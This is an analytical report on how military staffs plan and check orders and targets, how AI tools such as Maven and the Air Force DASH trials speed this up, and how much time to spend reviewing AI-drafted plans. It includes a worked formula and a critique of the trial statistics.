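# Speed and Oversight in AI-Assisted Military Planning

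## How military plans are made and checked

In military planning, a headquarters turns a task from above into orders for the units below. A staff of officers, each responsible for a field such as intelligence, artillery or supply, studies the task, proposes ways to carry it out and writes up the one that the commander picks. Plans soon go out of date, so the headquarters repeats this sequence, called the planning cycle, again and again. Staffs have recently begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this cycle, mostly reading and drafting, and AI tools also help to choose targets. These tools produce documents far faster than officers can, but someone still has to find the mistakes in those documents before other people act on them. The procedures that armies use to do this date from a time when people wrote everything.

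A check is any test of a planning product, by a person or a machine, before the next step relies on it. A check by a person is a review. An approval is a commander's formal decision to go ahead, which the commander can make after a careful review or without any review.

US Army headquarters plan using the military decision-making process (MDMP), a seven-step version of the planning cycle. ADP 5-0, the Army's basic manual on operations, defines it as an iterative method for understanding a situation and mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order, as reprinted in The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022), which replaced the planning chapters of an older staff manual, sets out the detailed procedure. The MDMP is still the primary planning process for division staffs, according to the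 U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a January 2026 lessons-learned paper on large-scale combat operations (LSCO).

### From the division's order to the brigade's

Take an armoured brigade of about 4,000 soldiers with three battalions of tanks and infantry. Its parent division orders it to defend a river bridge for three days so that other units can cross. The brigade has 72 hours to prepare.

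The first step, receipt of mission, begins with the division's order. The staff collects maps, intelligence reports and information on the current state of its own units, and plans how to use the time it has. This step produces only some initial guidance from the commander, a timeline, and a warning order, a short notice that lets the battalions start moving fuel and ammunition before the full order exists.

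In mission analysis, the staff uses the division's order, the division's intelligence products and the commander's initial guidance to work out what the division has asked for. Some tasks are explicit, such as holding the bridge. The staff has to infer others, such as keeping the approach road open and keeping enemy drones away from the span. There are also limits, such as a ban on blowing up the bridge without the division's permission. Where facts are missing, the staff makes assumptions so that planning can go on. Here it assumes that the river is too deep for enemy tanks to ford within 15 kilometres of the bridge. Meanwhile, the intelligence section studies the ground and describes what the enemy will probably do. The step produces a short mission statement, the commander's intent and planning guidance, a list of what the commander most needs to find out, and criteria for judging plans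 later.

The staff presents all this to the commander in the mission analysis brief, the first formal check in the cycle. If a commander who knows the river objects to the assumption about fords at this point, the staff loses perhaps an hour. The same objection later would set the staff back much further. An older Army handbook, the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, warns that early errors become "increasingly problematic as planning continues".

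Course of action (COA) development turns the mission statement and guidance into candidate plans, each a sketch map with a written statement of who does what. The brigade's staff draws up a defence at the river bank, with two battalions dug in beside the bridge, and a counterattack plan, with a thin line at the river and most of the tanks held back. It also draws up a second bank defence in which the two forward battalions swap places. Each plan then has to pass five screening criteria:

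- Feasible: the brigade can do it with the time, space and resources it has.
- Acceptable: the likely gain is worth the cost and risk.
- Suitable: it accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent.
- Distinguishable: it differs in substance from the other plans.
- Complete: it covers the mission from beginning to end. The test in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* is whether the plan addresses all the tasks.

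The staff drops the version with swapped battalions because it fails the test for distinguishability. The test for completeness has a weakness that matters whenever a staff works fast. The officers check the plan against the task list from mission analysis, so the test won't reveal a task they missed in the division's order.

COA analysis means wargaming. The staff plays out each plan in turns, using its sketch and narrative, the latest estimates from every section and the commander's criteria. The brigade acts, an intelligence officer answers as the enemy, and the brigade responds. In the wargame of the bank defence, the artillery runs out of shells on the second night, so the staff adds a resupply run. Wargaming produces improved plans, a timetable that coordinates the actions of all the units, and a list of points at which the commander will have to make a decision. The Marine Corps Association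 also includes branches and sequels, which are outline plans for what might go differently and for what comes next. The wargame is the most searching check before the order goes out, because it makes officers from different fields confront each other's work. But the officer playing the enemy usually shares the staff's beliefs about the terrain, so if everyone believes the river has no ford, nobody tests a crossing upstream.

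In COA comparison, the staff evaluates the surviving plans against the commander's criteria, often in a weighted table. Suppose that holding the bridge has a weight of 3, low losses 2 and simplicity 1, and that the staff scores each plan from 1 to 3, with 3 the best. The bank defence scores 3, 1 and 3, for a total of (3 × 3) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 14. The counterattack plan scores 2, 3 and 1, for a total of 13. If the weight on low losses rises to 3, the counterattack plan wins by 16 to 15. The staff's recommendation can therefore depend on a weight that nobody debated. In April 2016, a change to the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) corrected errors in its instructions for weighting the criteria.

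At COA approval, the commander accepts the recommended plan, alters it, or sends the staff back to work. Our commander chooses the bank defence but keeps one tank company in reserve. The commander returns the approved plan to the staff with a final version of the commander's guidance, and the battalions receive another warning order. At this point the commander has seen a briefing and a sketch, and relies on the staff for the detailed work behind them.

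Orders production turns the approved plan into an operation order of five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal), with annexes for artillery, engineers and other functions. Before the order goes out, officers check the main text against the annexes, then the whole against the division's order and those of neighbouring brigades. In the second check, they should notice gaps such as a kilometre of river bank, at the boundary with the brigade upstream, that neither brigade covers.

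### Checks after the order goes out

After receiving the order, the battalion commanders tell the brigade commander what they understand their task to be. If one of them thinks the task is to delay the enemy when it is to hold, the mistake shows in the first few sentences. Later, once they have made their own plans, they brief the brigade commander on how they intend to carry out the task. Finally, the leaders rehearse, typically by walking through the operation in sequence on a large model of the ground.

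Rehearsals catch problems that earlier checks have missed. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls watching an airborne infantry battalion at a training area in Hohenfels, Germany, prepare a night attack in which four companies had to use the same route into a town. When the commander asked for final questions at the end of the rehearsal, one company commander asked about the order of march. The battalion's senior officers had not settled it, so they improvised an answer, and the four company commanders stayed behind to talk through what else was unclear. The rehearsal exposed the gap, but very late, and it relied on the people who would have to drive the route to notice it.

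During the operation, the staff compares its forecasts with events and revises the plan, which starts the cycle again. How well a staff can do this depends on its size. According to the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staff officers, higher headquarters have a dedicated core of analysts for this work, while brigades and smaller units usually depend on the direct observation and judgment of the commander and staff.

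### The one-third/two-thirds rule

A brigade that plans for too long leaves its battalions too little time to plan. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters uses one-third of the available time for its own planning and leaves two-thirds to its subordinates, who then apply the same rule. If a brigade has 72 hours to get ready, its staff may use 24, leaving 48 for its battalions. A battalion uses 16 of those and leaves 32 to its companies, and a company uses just under 11 and leaves about 21 to its platoons. If the brigade starts with T hours, T × (2/3)ⁿ hours remain after n levels of headquarters have taken their share.

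If the brigade overruns by 12 hours and every level below it still keeps to the rule, the platoons have only 16 hours left for their own planning, digging and rehearsals. Warning orders ease the time pressure by letting battalions start work while the brigade is still planning, but they also pass on the brigade's early mistakes sooner.

The brigade has 24 hours for the mission analysis brief, the screening, the wargame and the comparison of orders, as well as the writing. A staff running late still has to produce the order, but it can cut the wargame short. This is the main reason faster drafting appeals to people who care about checking as well as people who care about speed.

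### Deliberate and crisis planning

The order to hold the bridge is an example of crisis planning, in which the staff has hours or days to respond to something that has already happened. Deliberate planning begins months or years ahead, for wars that may never happen. Both kinds of planning follow nearly the same steps. Headquarters that combine several services use a joint planning process with a sequence much like the Army's. Because this process serves both kinds of planning, the 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, JP 5-0, dropped "deliberate" and "crisis action" as formal terms. The distinction remains in practice because the time available differs. According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, outside events typically drive the work in a crisis, and time is almost always short.

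A deliberate plan can go through repeated reviews by other commands and government departments. A staff planning in a crisis may have only a day, so it saves time by starting from an existing plan. It then uses maps, assumptions and target files that other people checked for different circumstances, perhaps years earlier.

### The targeting cycle

Choosing what to strike has a cycle of its own, which runs alongside the planning cycle and takes its aims from mission analysis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases:

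1. the commander's objectives and guidance
2. target development
3. capabilities analysis, or matching weapons to targets
4. the commander's decision and the assignment of forces
5. mission planning and execution
6. assessment of the results

Staffs today may be working from a newer text. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* shows that by March 2025 only holders of a government access card could read the current joint manuals on planning and targeting.

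Suppose analysts believe a warehouse across the river holds the ammunition for the enemy's assault, and the brigade wants it destroyed. The analysts open an electronic folder on the building and add information until the warehouse qualifies as a candidate target. Four judgments remain between the folder and a strike, and they are easy to confuse with one another.

In vetting, analysts from the wider intelligence agencies check the intelligence by assessing whether the building really is an ammunition store and whether civilians also use it. Vetting is optional in the 2018 publication. The joint force commander, who leads the whole multi-service force, can request it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or dual use, and the agencies' answers do not limit the commander's authority to strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reason that vetting every target would strain the agencies and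 take attention away from the risky cases.

Validation, usually done by a board, checks whether striking a target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A board can apply these criteria correctly and still approve a target that has been misidentified. For example, if a warehouse became a clinic last year but the target folder still lists it as an ammunition store, the board will assess it as an ammunition store and find it a lawful and useful target. Checking the no-strike list, which covers protected places such as hospitals and schools, helps only if somebody has added the clinic to it.

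Collateral damage estimation follows in phase 3. Trained and certified staff estimate what a particular weapon would do to the people and property around the target. They too start from the information about the building in the folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow commanders to decide whether to strike based on casualty figures alone.

Strike authority is the power to order a strike. Normally the joint force commander approves a prioritised list of targets or delegates that approval. When the expected collateral damage exceeds the limits for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

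The warehouse does not move, so the staff has time for all this. A missile launcher that drives into view goes through dynamic targeting, a compressed sequence of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, usually within the current 24 hours. The same general standards of rigour apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staffs may know less about such a target when they strike it. The staff also uses this sequence for planned targets in phase 5, as a last check that the target still matters and that its location is right.

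NATO's procedures resemble the American ones but give governments a larger role. The North Atlantic Council, in which all member states decide by consensus, approves the alliance's top-level operation plans and decides what goes on the no-strike list. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting manual, Germany said that the Council may list a place for policy reasons, so attacking a listed place does not always break the law. NATO also defines a target more broadly than the United States does, including people whose attitudes a commander hopes to change. In edition B of *AJP-3.9*, the United States reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations.

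### Where AI tools enter

AI tools now help to extract tasks from orders, draft documents, generate courses of action (COAs) and rank targets. Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in which one tool pulled tasks, limits and deadlines out of the division's order and another drafted the mission analysis. For the brigade's own order, the lead planner talked through the scheme for twenty minutes and an AI tool turned the transcript into a first draft in Army format. To help check the plan, the brigade's executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions about it. Section chiefs caught wrong unit names and nonexistent control measures (the lines and points on a map that coordinate units) in the tools' output. The officers kept AI out of COA development, but others are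 trying it there. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several COAs for a staff to consider.

The main American tool for targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. US forces use it to combine intelligence and to support planning and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with software for spotting objects in drone video. The platform puts data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map, marks objects that might be targets, and helps staff rank them and pair them with weapons. NATO bought a version in 2025. Maven is a decision support system, meaning software that gathers information or proposes options and leaves the decision to a person. Its suggestions come early in the targeting cycle, before validation,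 and under the 2018 publication the commander decides whether anyone outside the command vets them.

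## What faster planning gains and what checking costs

A staff that once needed sixteen hours to draft an order and now needs four has saved twelve. It can spend those hours checking the order or send it out early. The best-known argument for sending it early comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who took up military history after he retired in 1975.

### The OODA loop

*A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of Boyd's briefing slides, argues that a force wins by getting inside its adversary's OODA loop, which means observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster than the adversary does. A force observes by gathering information about the enemy, the ground and its own side, and orients by turning that information into a picture of what is going on. It then decides what to do and does it, which changes the situation, so both sides have to observe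 again.

The idea grew out of air combat. *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' manual on tactics, reports that American pilots in the Korean War shot down about ten enemy aircraft for each one they lost. The enemy's MiG-15 climbed and accelerated faster than the American F-86 and turned better in a long turn. But the F-86 had powered controls that let its pilot switch manoeuvres faster, and a bubble canopy that gave him a better view. American pilots drew the MiGs into a series of manoeuvres and gained a little advantage with each change until they had the better position.

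The same thing can happen on the ground. Suppose the brigade defending the river bridge needs six hours for each turn of the loop and the enemy needs nine. The brigade acts at hours 6, 12 and 18. The enemy acts at hours 9 and 18, but its second action is based on what its scouts saw at hour 9, so it strikes positions the brigade left at hour 12. The brigade has the higher tempo, meaning it acts more often than its opponent.

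Boyd expected speed to do more than provide a head start. He argued that an enemy who keeps misreading events grows confused, over-reacts to some moves and under-reacts to others, and finally collapses into disorder. The Marine Corps built this claim into its doctrine.

### What a headquarters can do with a saved hour

The U.S. Army's 2026 paper on division planning quotes an Army manual that calls a plan an "interim product" based on what the staff understood at one moment. That understanding can quickly go out of date. If an enemy battery has a 3 per cent chance of moving each hour, the chance that it is still where the scouts found it is 78 per cent after eight hours (0.97⁸) and 48 per cent after 24. Review adds to the delay, so the longer a staff spends checking the battery's location, the more likely it is that the battery has moved.

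Subordinates also need the time. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, every hour that a brigade saves can go to its battalions, companies and platoons, which have the least to spare. According to *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (Perez, 2025), a short planning exercise at an Army school gives junior leaders four to eight hours, while a changed order in the field may give them one or two. The Marines have a compressed planning procedure for such cases. As described in The Lightning Press' *R2P2 Rapid Response Planning Process*, it lets a Marine expeditionary unit plan certain tasks and begin them within six hours, and is meant to leave the troops as much time as possible to prepare. It depends heavily on procedures that the unit worked out beforehand. One argument, made in an article in the trade publication Soldier Systems Daily, is that company commanders need to spend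 less time on the repetitive mechanics of planning so that they can give that time back to their platoons, and that they do not need AI to choose a firing position.

Some kinds of support have long lead times. The U.S. Army's *Balancing Integration and Synchronization in Planning* advises divisions to give their targeting staff enough detail to request effects, such as air strikes, 72 to 96 hours before they need them. A staff that plans only a day or two ahead can't use such support, a problem the paper describes from a division-level exercise.

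Planners can also use the time saved by faster planning for checking. The Army's observers at division exercises typically see plans go straight from course of action (COA) development to targeting without a wargame. Divisions tend to schedule one planning meeting a day and try to fit several steps into it, but a properly manned planning cell needs about two days for the whole process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported in 2015 that units short of time often omitted steps, and that most trainers thought this often degraded the mission.

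### Opponents who skip review

The case for speed so far applies against any enemy, but a stronger version assumes an enemy that has stopped checking its machines' decisions. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argues that AI can cut the time needed for observation and orientation to almost nothing, but that a loop in which a person decides still runs at human speed. On this argument, an opponent willing to let machines decide would act orders of magnitude faster.

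The essay's best evidence comes from computer security. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That interval fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If attackers need minutes and the defender's repair has to wait for a reviewer, the defender may lose the network.

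This evidence doesn't apply easily to a military headquarters. A software repair can take effect in seconds, but a tank battalion needs hours to move, however quickly it gets its orders. The essay limits its argument to a specific class of decisions and lists planning among the fields where people add real value. It names no country that has removed people from military planning. It also has no evidence on how Chinese staffs check what their planning software produces, which an American officer worried about China would want to know.

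A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, is more cautious. It accepts that Western forces have to match their adversaries' capabilities, but argues that restraint holds alliances together and sustains public support for a war. A force that drops its safeguards to keep up may lose those advantages.

### People inside machine-speed processes

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, go further and argue that adding people to a very fast process can make its decisions worse. Their central image comes from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they fall behind and hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

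In war, they argue, sensors and drones will require decisions faster than people can make them. A backlog forms, and because each decision depends on earlier ones, later decisions rest on increasingly outdated information. The officers at the bottleneck then improvise, although a person still formally controls every decision. Some bundle so many small recommendations into one approval that they no longer know what they are approving. Others accept whatever the machine recommends. Still others change the settings without permission, marking urgent decisions as routine, asking for shorter summaries or letting the software handle more cases alone. Each change reduces one officer's workload but disrupts other parts of the system that depend on that officer's work.

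Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal systems that can decide without people are probably inevitable. Their evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. It consists mainly of theories about stress and accidents, along with the reported words of two people who used Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select targets in Gaza. They cite no experiment that compares people and machines at the same task under the same pressure.

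The description of the bottleneck is more persuasive than the proposed remedy. A headquarters can often prevent a backlog, because it decides how many plans to ask the software for and can add reviewers. The War on the Rocks essay calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, a rate widely cited for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That assumes one team handles the targets one at a time. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost 29 minutes for each. Hill and Gerras doubt that an overloaded officer could find help when everyone else is overloaded too. That objection is fair in the middle of a battle, but weaker for targets and plans that a staff can review days earlier.

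The Cipher Brief essay describes the same problem but does not settle on a remedy. If reviewers can't properly check the machine's work, requiring their signature delays the plan without making it safer. In that case, commanders should either slow or narrow the process until real review is possible, or admit that the machine is making the decisions and design controls for that.

### When acting sooner does not help

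Boyd's admirers complain that people reduce his work to the slogan that the shorter loop always wins. INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, calls this an over-simplification. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, explains in his introduction to them that rapidity includes knowing when to slow down.

Speed matters only relative to the enemy's. In the Falklands in 1982, British troops moved slowly over bad ground in terrible weather, with much of their equipment on their backs. They still kept the initiative because the Argentine forces hardly moved once in position. The U.S. Marine Corps uses this example to show that a slow army can have a higher tempo than its enemy. The British could have taken another hour to check their plans and lost very little.

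For faster planning to bring an attack forward, planning must also be what is delaying it. If fuel trucks are already moving on a warning order and need ten hours to reach the battalions, the attack starts at the same time whether the full order arrives after two hours or six. The later order leaves the battalions four fewer hours for their own planning, which matters, but it gives the enemy no extra time.

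A fast but wrong plan can give the other side the advantage. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, on a website devoted to Boyd's ideas, describes a hypothetical contest in which the side with the faster loop misreads the situation and acts in the wrong direction, so its slower opponent controls events. It therefore ranks orientation as by far the most important part of the loop. In the brigade's case, suppose the staff wrongly assumes the river has no ford nearby and issues its order twelve hours early. The battalions dig in sooner, but in the wrong place. When enemy tanks cross upstream, the battalions must leave their trenches and move under fire, which puts them further behind than if they had received a correct order twelve hours later.

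Both sides of this argument often cite General George Patton. The Army's 2015 planning handbook opens with his remark that a good plan now beats a perfect plan next week. The Marine chapter quotes him on the difference between haste and speed. In his view, troops who attack in haste go in without reconnaissance or artillery support, and they start early but finish very slowly. Speed meant making those preparations first, so that the troops spent as little time as possible under fire.

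Sometimes waiting is the right move. According to the Marine chapter, defenders often counterattack too soon and push the enemy back when a later attack would have cut it off. The Marine Corps Association's *Adapt or Die* criticizes the Marines' main doctrinal manual for treating time only as speed and neglecting how long a war lasts, when opportunities open and the order of events. The tactics manual does better, with a whole passage on timing. A staff can use a deliberate wait to check its plan without losing tempo.

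Faster planning can also gain less when allies review AI recommendations differently. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, imagines two allied teams that receive the same intelligence but use different software settings. One fires on the software's recommendation and the other waits for a human review. The result is a delayed strike, duplicated surveillance and wasted fuel. The example is hypothetical, but NATO officials have acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems. Part of the harm comes from the mismatch, which the allies could remove by agreeing on a review time in advance.

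Much of a headquarters' planning is also for operations that are still days away. The Army paper describes a division on the second day of a three-day move through another unit's lines. One group of officers runs the move, another finishes the order for the river crossing that follows, and a third plans the defence after that. Spending an extra hour checking the plan for the defence does almost no harm. Delay can become much more harmful close to a deadline. If a request for aircraft is due 72 hours before the operation, a two-hour review does little harm when it starts 90 hours before, but starting it 73 hours before may mean losing the aircraft.

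### How long to check

The two costs can go into one formula. Let t be the hours a staff spends checking a plan, and c the cost of each hour of delay. Let p be the chance that the plan contains a serious error before checking, and L the loss if nobody catches it. The remaining quantity, τ (the Greek letter tau), describes how quickly checking finds errors: the chance that an error survives is 37 per cent after τ hours and 14 per cent after 2τ. The expected loss is

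E(t) = c·t + L·p·exp(−t/τ)

The first term grows with every hour of checking. The second shrinks, quickly at the start and then more and more slowly. The staff should keep checking as long as another minute removes more expected loss than it adds. To find where that stops, set the derivative to zero:

c − (L·p/τ)·exp(−t/τ) = 0

This gives exp(−t/τ) = cτ/(Lp), and therefore

t = τ·ln(Lp/(cτ))

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. If Lp is smaller than cτ, the formula gives a negative time and the best choice is t = 0, because even the first minute of checking loses more than it saves.

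Take p = 0.3, L = 100 and τ = 1 hour. Without any checking, the expected loss is 30.

| Cost per hour of delay (c) | Best checking time | Chance that an error remains | Cost of the delay | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 hours | 5% | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 1.1 hours | 10% | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| 30 | none | 30% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

These numbers bear on the argument about opponents who skip review. When each hour of delay adds a loss c of 5, a force that never checks has an expected loss of 30 per plan, while one that checks for 1.8 hours has an expected loss of 14. Skipping review makes sense only when c is at least Lp/τ, which is 30 an hour here. A fast opponent can raise c to that level in a missile attack or a cyberattack, but its speed justifies skipping review only for plans where it does so. For a plan that nobody needs until next week, c might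 be 0.1, and the best checking time would be 5.7 hours.

The formula also shows how much more checking a less reliable draft needs. Suppose an AI tool saves four hours of writing but doubles the chance of an error to 0.6. With c = 5, the best checking time rises by τ·ln 2, or about 42 minutes, to 2.5 hours, and the chance of an error afterwards is again 5 per cent. The staff still saves more than three hours, but only if the tool's errors are as easy to find as an officer's. If p is still 0.3 but fluent writing hides the errors so well that τ is three hours, the staff should check for 2.1 hours, and the total loss rises from 14 to about 25. At τ = 6, checking finds errors too slowly to be worth doing, and the better response is to find a faster way of checking.

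### What the formula leaves out

The formula represents checking as a single step at a steady rate, but a real planning cycle has several checks, and reviewers get tired. It also holds only if enough time would reveal every error. If a third of the errors are mistakes about the ground that nobody could find from a desk, checking can catch only the other two-thirds. The best time at c = 5 then falls to 1.4 hours, and an expected loss of 10 remains however long the staff works.

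In practice, staffs usually have to guess c, the loss from an hour's delay, and guessing too high does more harm than guessing too low. Suppose c is actually 5. A staff that guesses correctly has an expected loss of 14. A staff that guesses 20 will check for only 24 minutes and have an expected loss of 22. One that guesses 1.25, also off by a factor of four, will check for 3.2 hours and have an expected loss of 17.

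L can include many deaths. If 100 stands for a hundred people killed, then setting c at 5 assumes that every hour of delay causes five deaths. That may be true for a unit under fire, but often nobody knows. The formula also treats a 30 per cent chance of a hundred deaths as equal to thirty certain deaths, which a commander may reasonably reject. For attacks, the law of war requires feasible precautions to verify a target, so a commander must take them even when the formula gives t = 0.

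Delay and error affect different people. The commander feels a delay within hours, as troops wait in the open and the division asks why the attack has not started. An error harms the people inside a clinic that the target folder lists as an ammunition store, and they have no say in the number assigned to delay or to error. Commanders have a stake in avoiding errors because, as the War on the Rocks essay points out, a bad strike can end their careers and possibly send them to prison. But that penalty comes later, and only if an investigation traces the error to them. Pressure from above to move faster, which now includes the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, gives them a further reason to set c too high.

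## What experiments with AI planning tools measured

How long a staff should spend checking an AI draft depends on how often these drafts contain serious errors and how quickly reviewers find them. Most public trials of AI planning tools have measured how quickly the tools write. A few have also counted errors in the output, but there is very little evidence on how well people catch them.

The US Air Force has run the largest set of trials, a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas that began in April 2025 and is called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each one, programmers from several companies and one military team build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force divides command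 and control into 52 separate decisions. Each DASH in 2025 tested software for one of them.

### DASH 1: choosing what to do about a target

The tools in DASH 1 recommended which actions were possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account by an Air Force public affairs writer, says that American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar but not identical one with the new software.

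With the software, the average decision took one-seventh as long. The tools also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said machine errors were "on par with human error". Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* presents the result as a gain in quantity with no loss of quality.

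Everyone worked without the software first, so by the second scenario they had already practised on that kind of problem. Practice may explain some of the sevenfold change, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the crews start with the software.

The statement about errors is hard to use because the Air Force did not publish the human error rate. Even if the rates were equal, the number of errors would rise with the output. Suppose a crew working alone produces eight valid solutions and two flawed ones. Tripling the valid solutions at the same error rate would give 24 valid and six flawed, so a reviewer would have six errors to find instead of two.

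### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

The second experiment, in July 2025, tested tools that choose the best available weapon for a given target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or around 300 per problem, which is more than anyone could read in that time.

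Officials gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, said a tool took about eight seconds to produce ten COAs, while the operators took about 16 minutes to produce three. The tool was therefore 120 times faster in total time. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided both times by the number of COAs and put the gain at 400 times per COA. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. One battle manager said the unaided task took about ten minutes. Ohlund's figure may include steps that Claude's leaves out, such as the time people took to choose an option, but he did not explain how the team calculated it.

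Accounts also differ on quality. According to the official account, the software was about as accurate as humans, but Claude told reporters that the machine's COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a tool that recommends a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather, which can block the sensor's view of the target.

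Both statements can be true, because people also produce plans that would fail. But a reviewer needs to know how many errors there are and what kind, and the only clue in the official account is that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The higher figure is an estimate, since the changed version was not part of the experiment. If a tool produces 6,000 solutions, 1,800 are invalid at 70 per cent validity and 600 are still invalid at 90 per cent.

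Operators may never see most of those. Ohlund said the tools ranked their recommendations by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the situation, so a battle manager might look only at the first few. The most useful measure would then be how often the top-ranked option was valid, but the Air Force hasn't released that figure. It will matter more if battle managers take the role Ohlund describes in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, in which the computer makes and sorts all the recommendations and a person only makes some final decisions.

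The War Zone's headline calls the errors hallucinations, a term that usually refers to facts a model has made up. In Claude's example, however, the weapon, target and range could all be correct, but the tool did not consider the weather. A reviewer who checks every stated fact against the source data would find nothing wrong. The tool can also repeat this omission in every recommendation for an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, whereas a battle manager who forgets the forecast once may remember it for the next target.

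Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks. He expected later tools to account for such factors. That is plausible for weather, which programmers now know to include, but it does not help with factors nobody has thought of yet.

### DASH 3: the 97 per cent figure

DASH 3, in September 2025, came closer to what a planning staff does because the tools had to build whole COAs, adding refuelling, jamming, reconnaissance and timing to the main action. Seven teams of programmers took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools generated COAs in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. The best tool's COAs were "viable and tactically valid" 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the human ones.

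The 97 per cent figure is the best tool's score, not the average for all seven. Picking the top scorer after the results are in makes a tool look better than it is. Suppose each of the seven tools had an 85 per cent chance of producing a viable COA, and graders examined 30 COAs from each. By luck alone, the best of the seven would score about 93 per cent on average and reach 97 per cent in roughly three experiments out of ten. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but it could account for several points. The Air Force has not published the other six tools' scores, which would show how many.

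The best tool also worked from unusually clean data. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explains that people and machines received the same 20 or so pages of material, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Before the test, the company behind the best tool put all of that data into a consistent form and translated the written parts for its software. Neither the 19-minute nor the one-minute figure includes this preparation. A headquarters in combat receives late and contradictory reports, so someone would have to repeat this preparation many times.

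The people behind the human score worked under poor conditions. The organisers gave them an hour to solve problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, which most had not trained for, and deliberately put them under pressure. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the systems and data they knew. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare, although the group also included senior operators, according to SIGNAL Media. The 48 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff plans in its own field, though it may be more relevant to the first days of a war, when staffs are tired and face unfamiliar problems.

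DASH 2 only partly tested weather, the cause of Claude's example. The simulation could not handle weather properly, so staff added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, a practice called white carding. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons away from cloudy targets.

Little is public about how the Air Force judged the courses of action (COAs). Breaking Defense reports that the service evaluated them, but not who graded them, how many COAs the graders examined, or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. If they knew, their expectations could have raised or lowered the scores. A War on the Rocks article on headquarters staffing explains validity as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan can satisfy those limits and still rely on a false report about where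 the enemy is.

Both percentages also measure the quality of the options, and the published results don't show which options the operators chose. If a crew writes three COAs and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one is viable. The outcome then depends on whether the crew can identify a viable one. Likewise, the 3 per cent of bad COAs from the best tool do no harm if the operators reject them.

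The time needed to finish a COA is also missing. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If an operator needed ten minutes to complete such a draft, the whole job would take 11 minutes instead of 19. That would still be useful, but the crew would be less than twice as fast, while the software alone is 19 times as fast.

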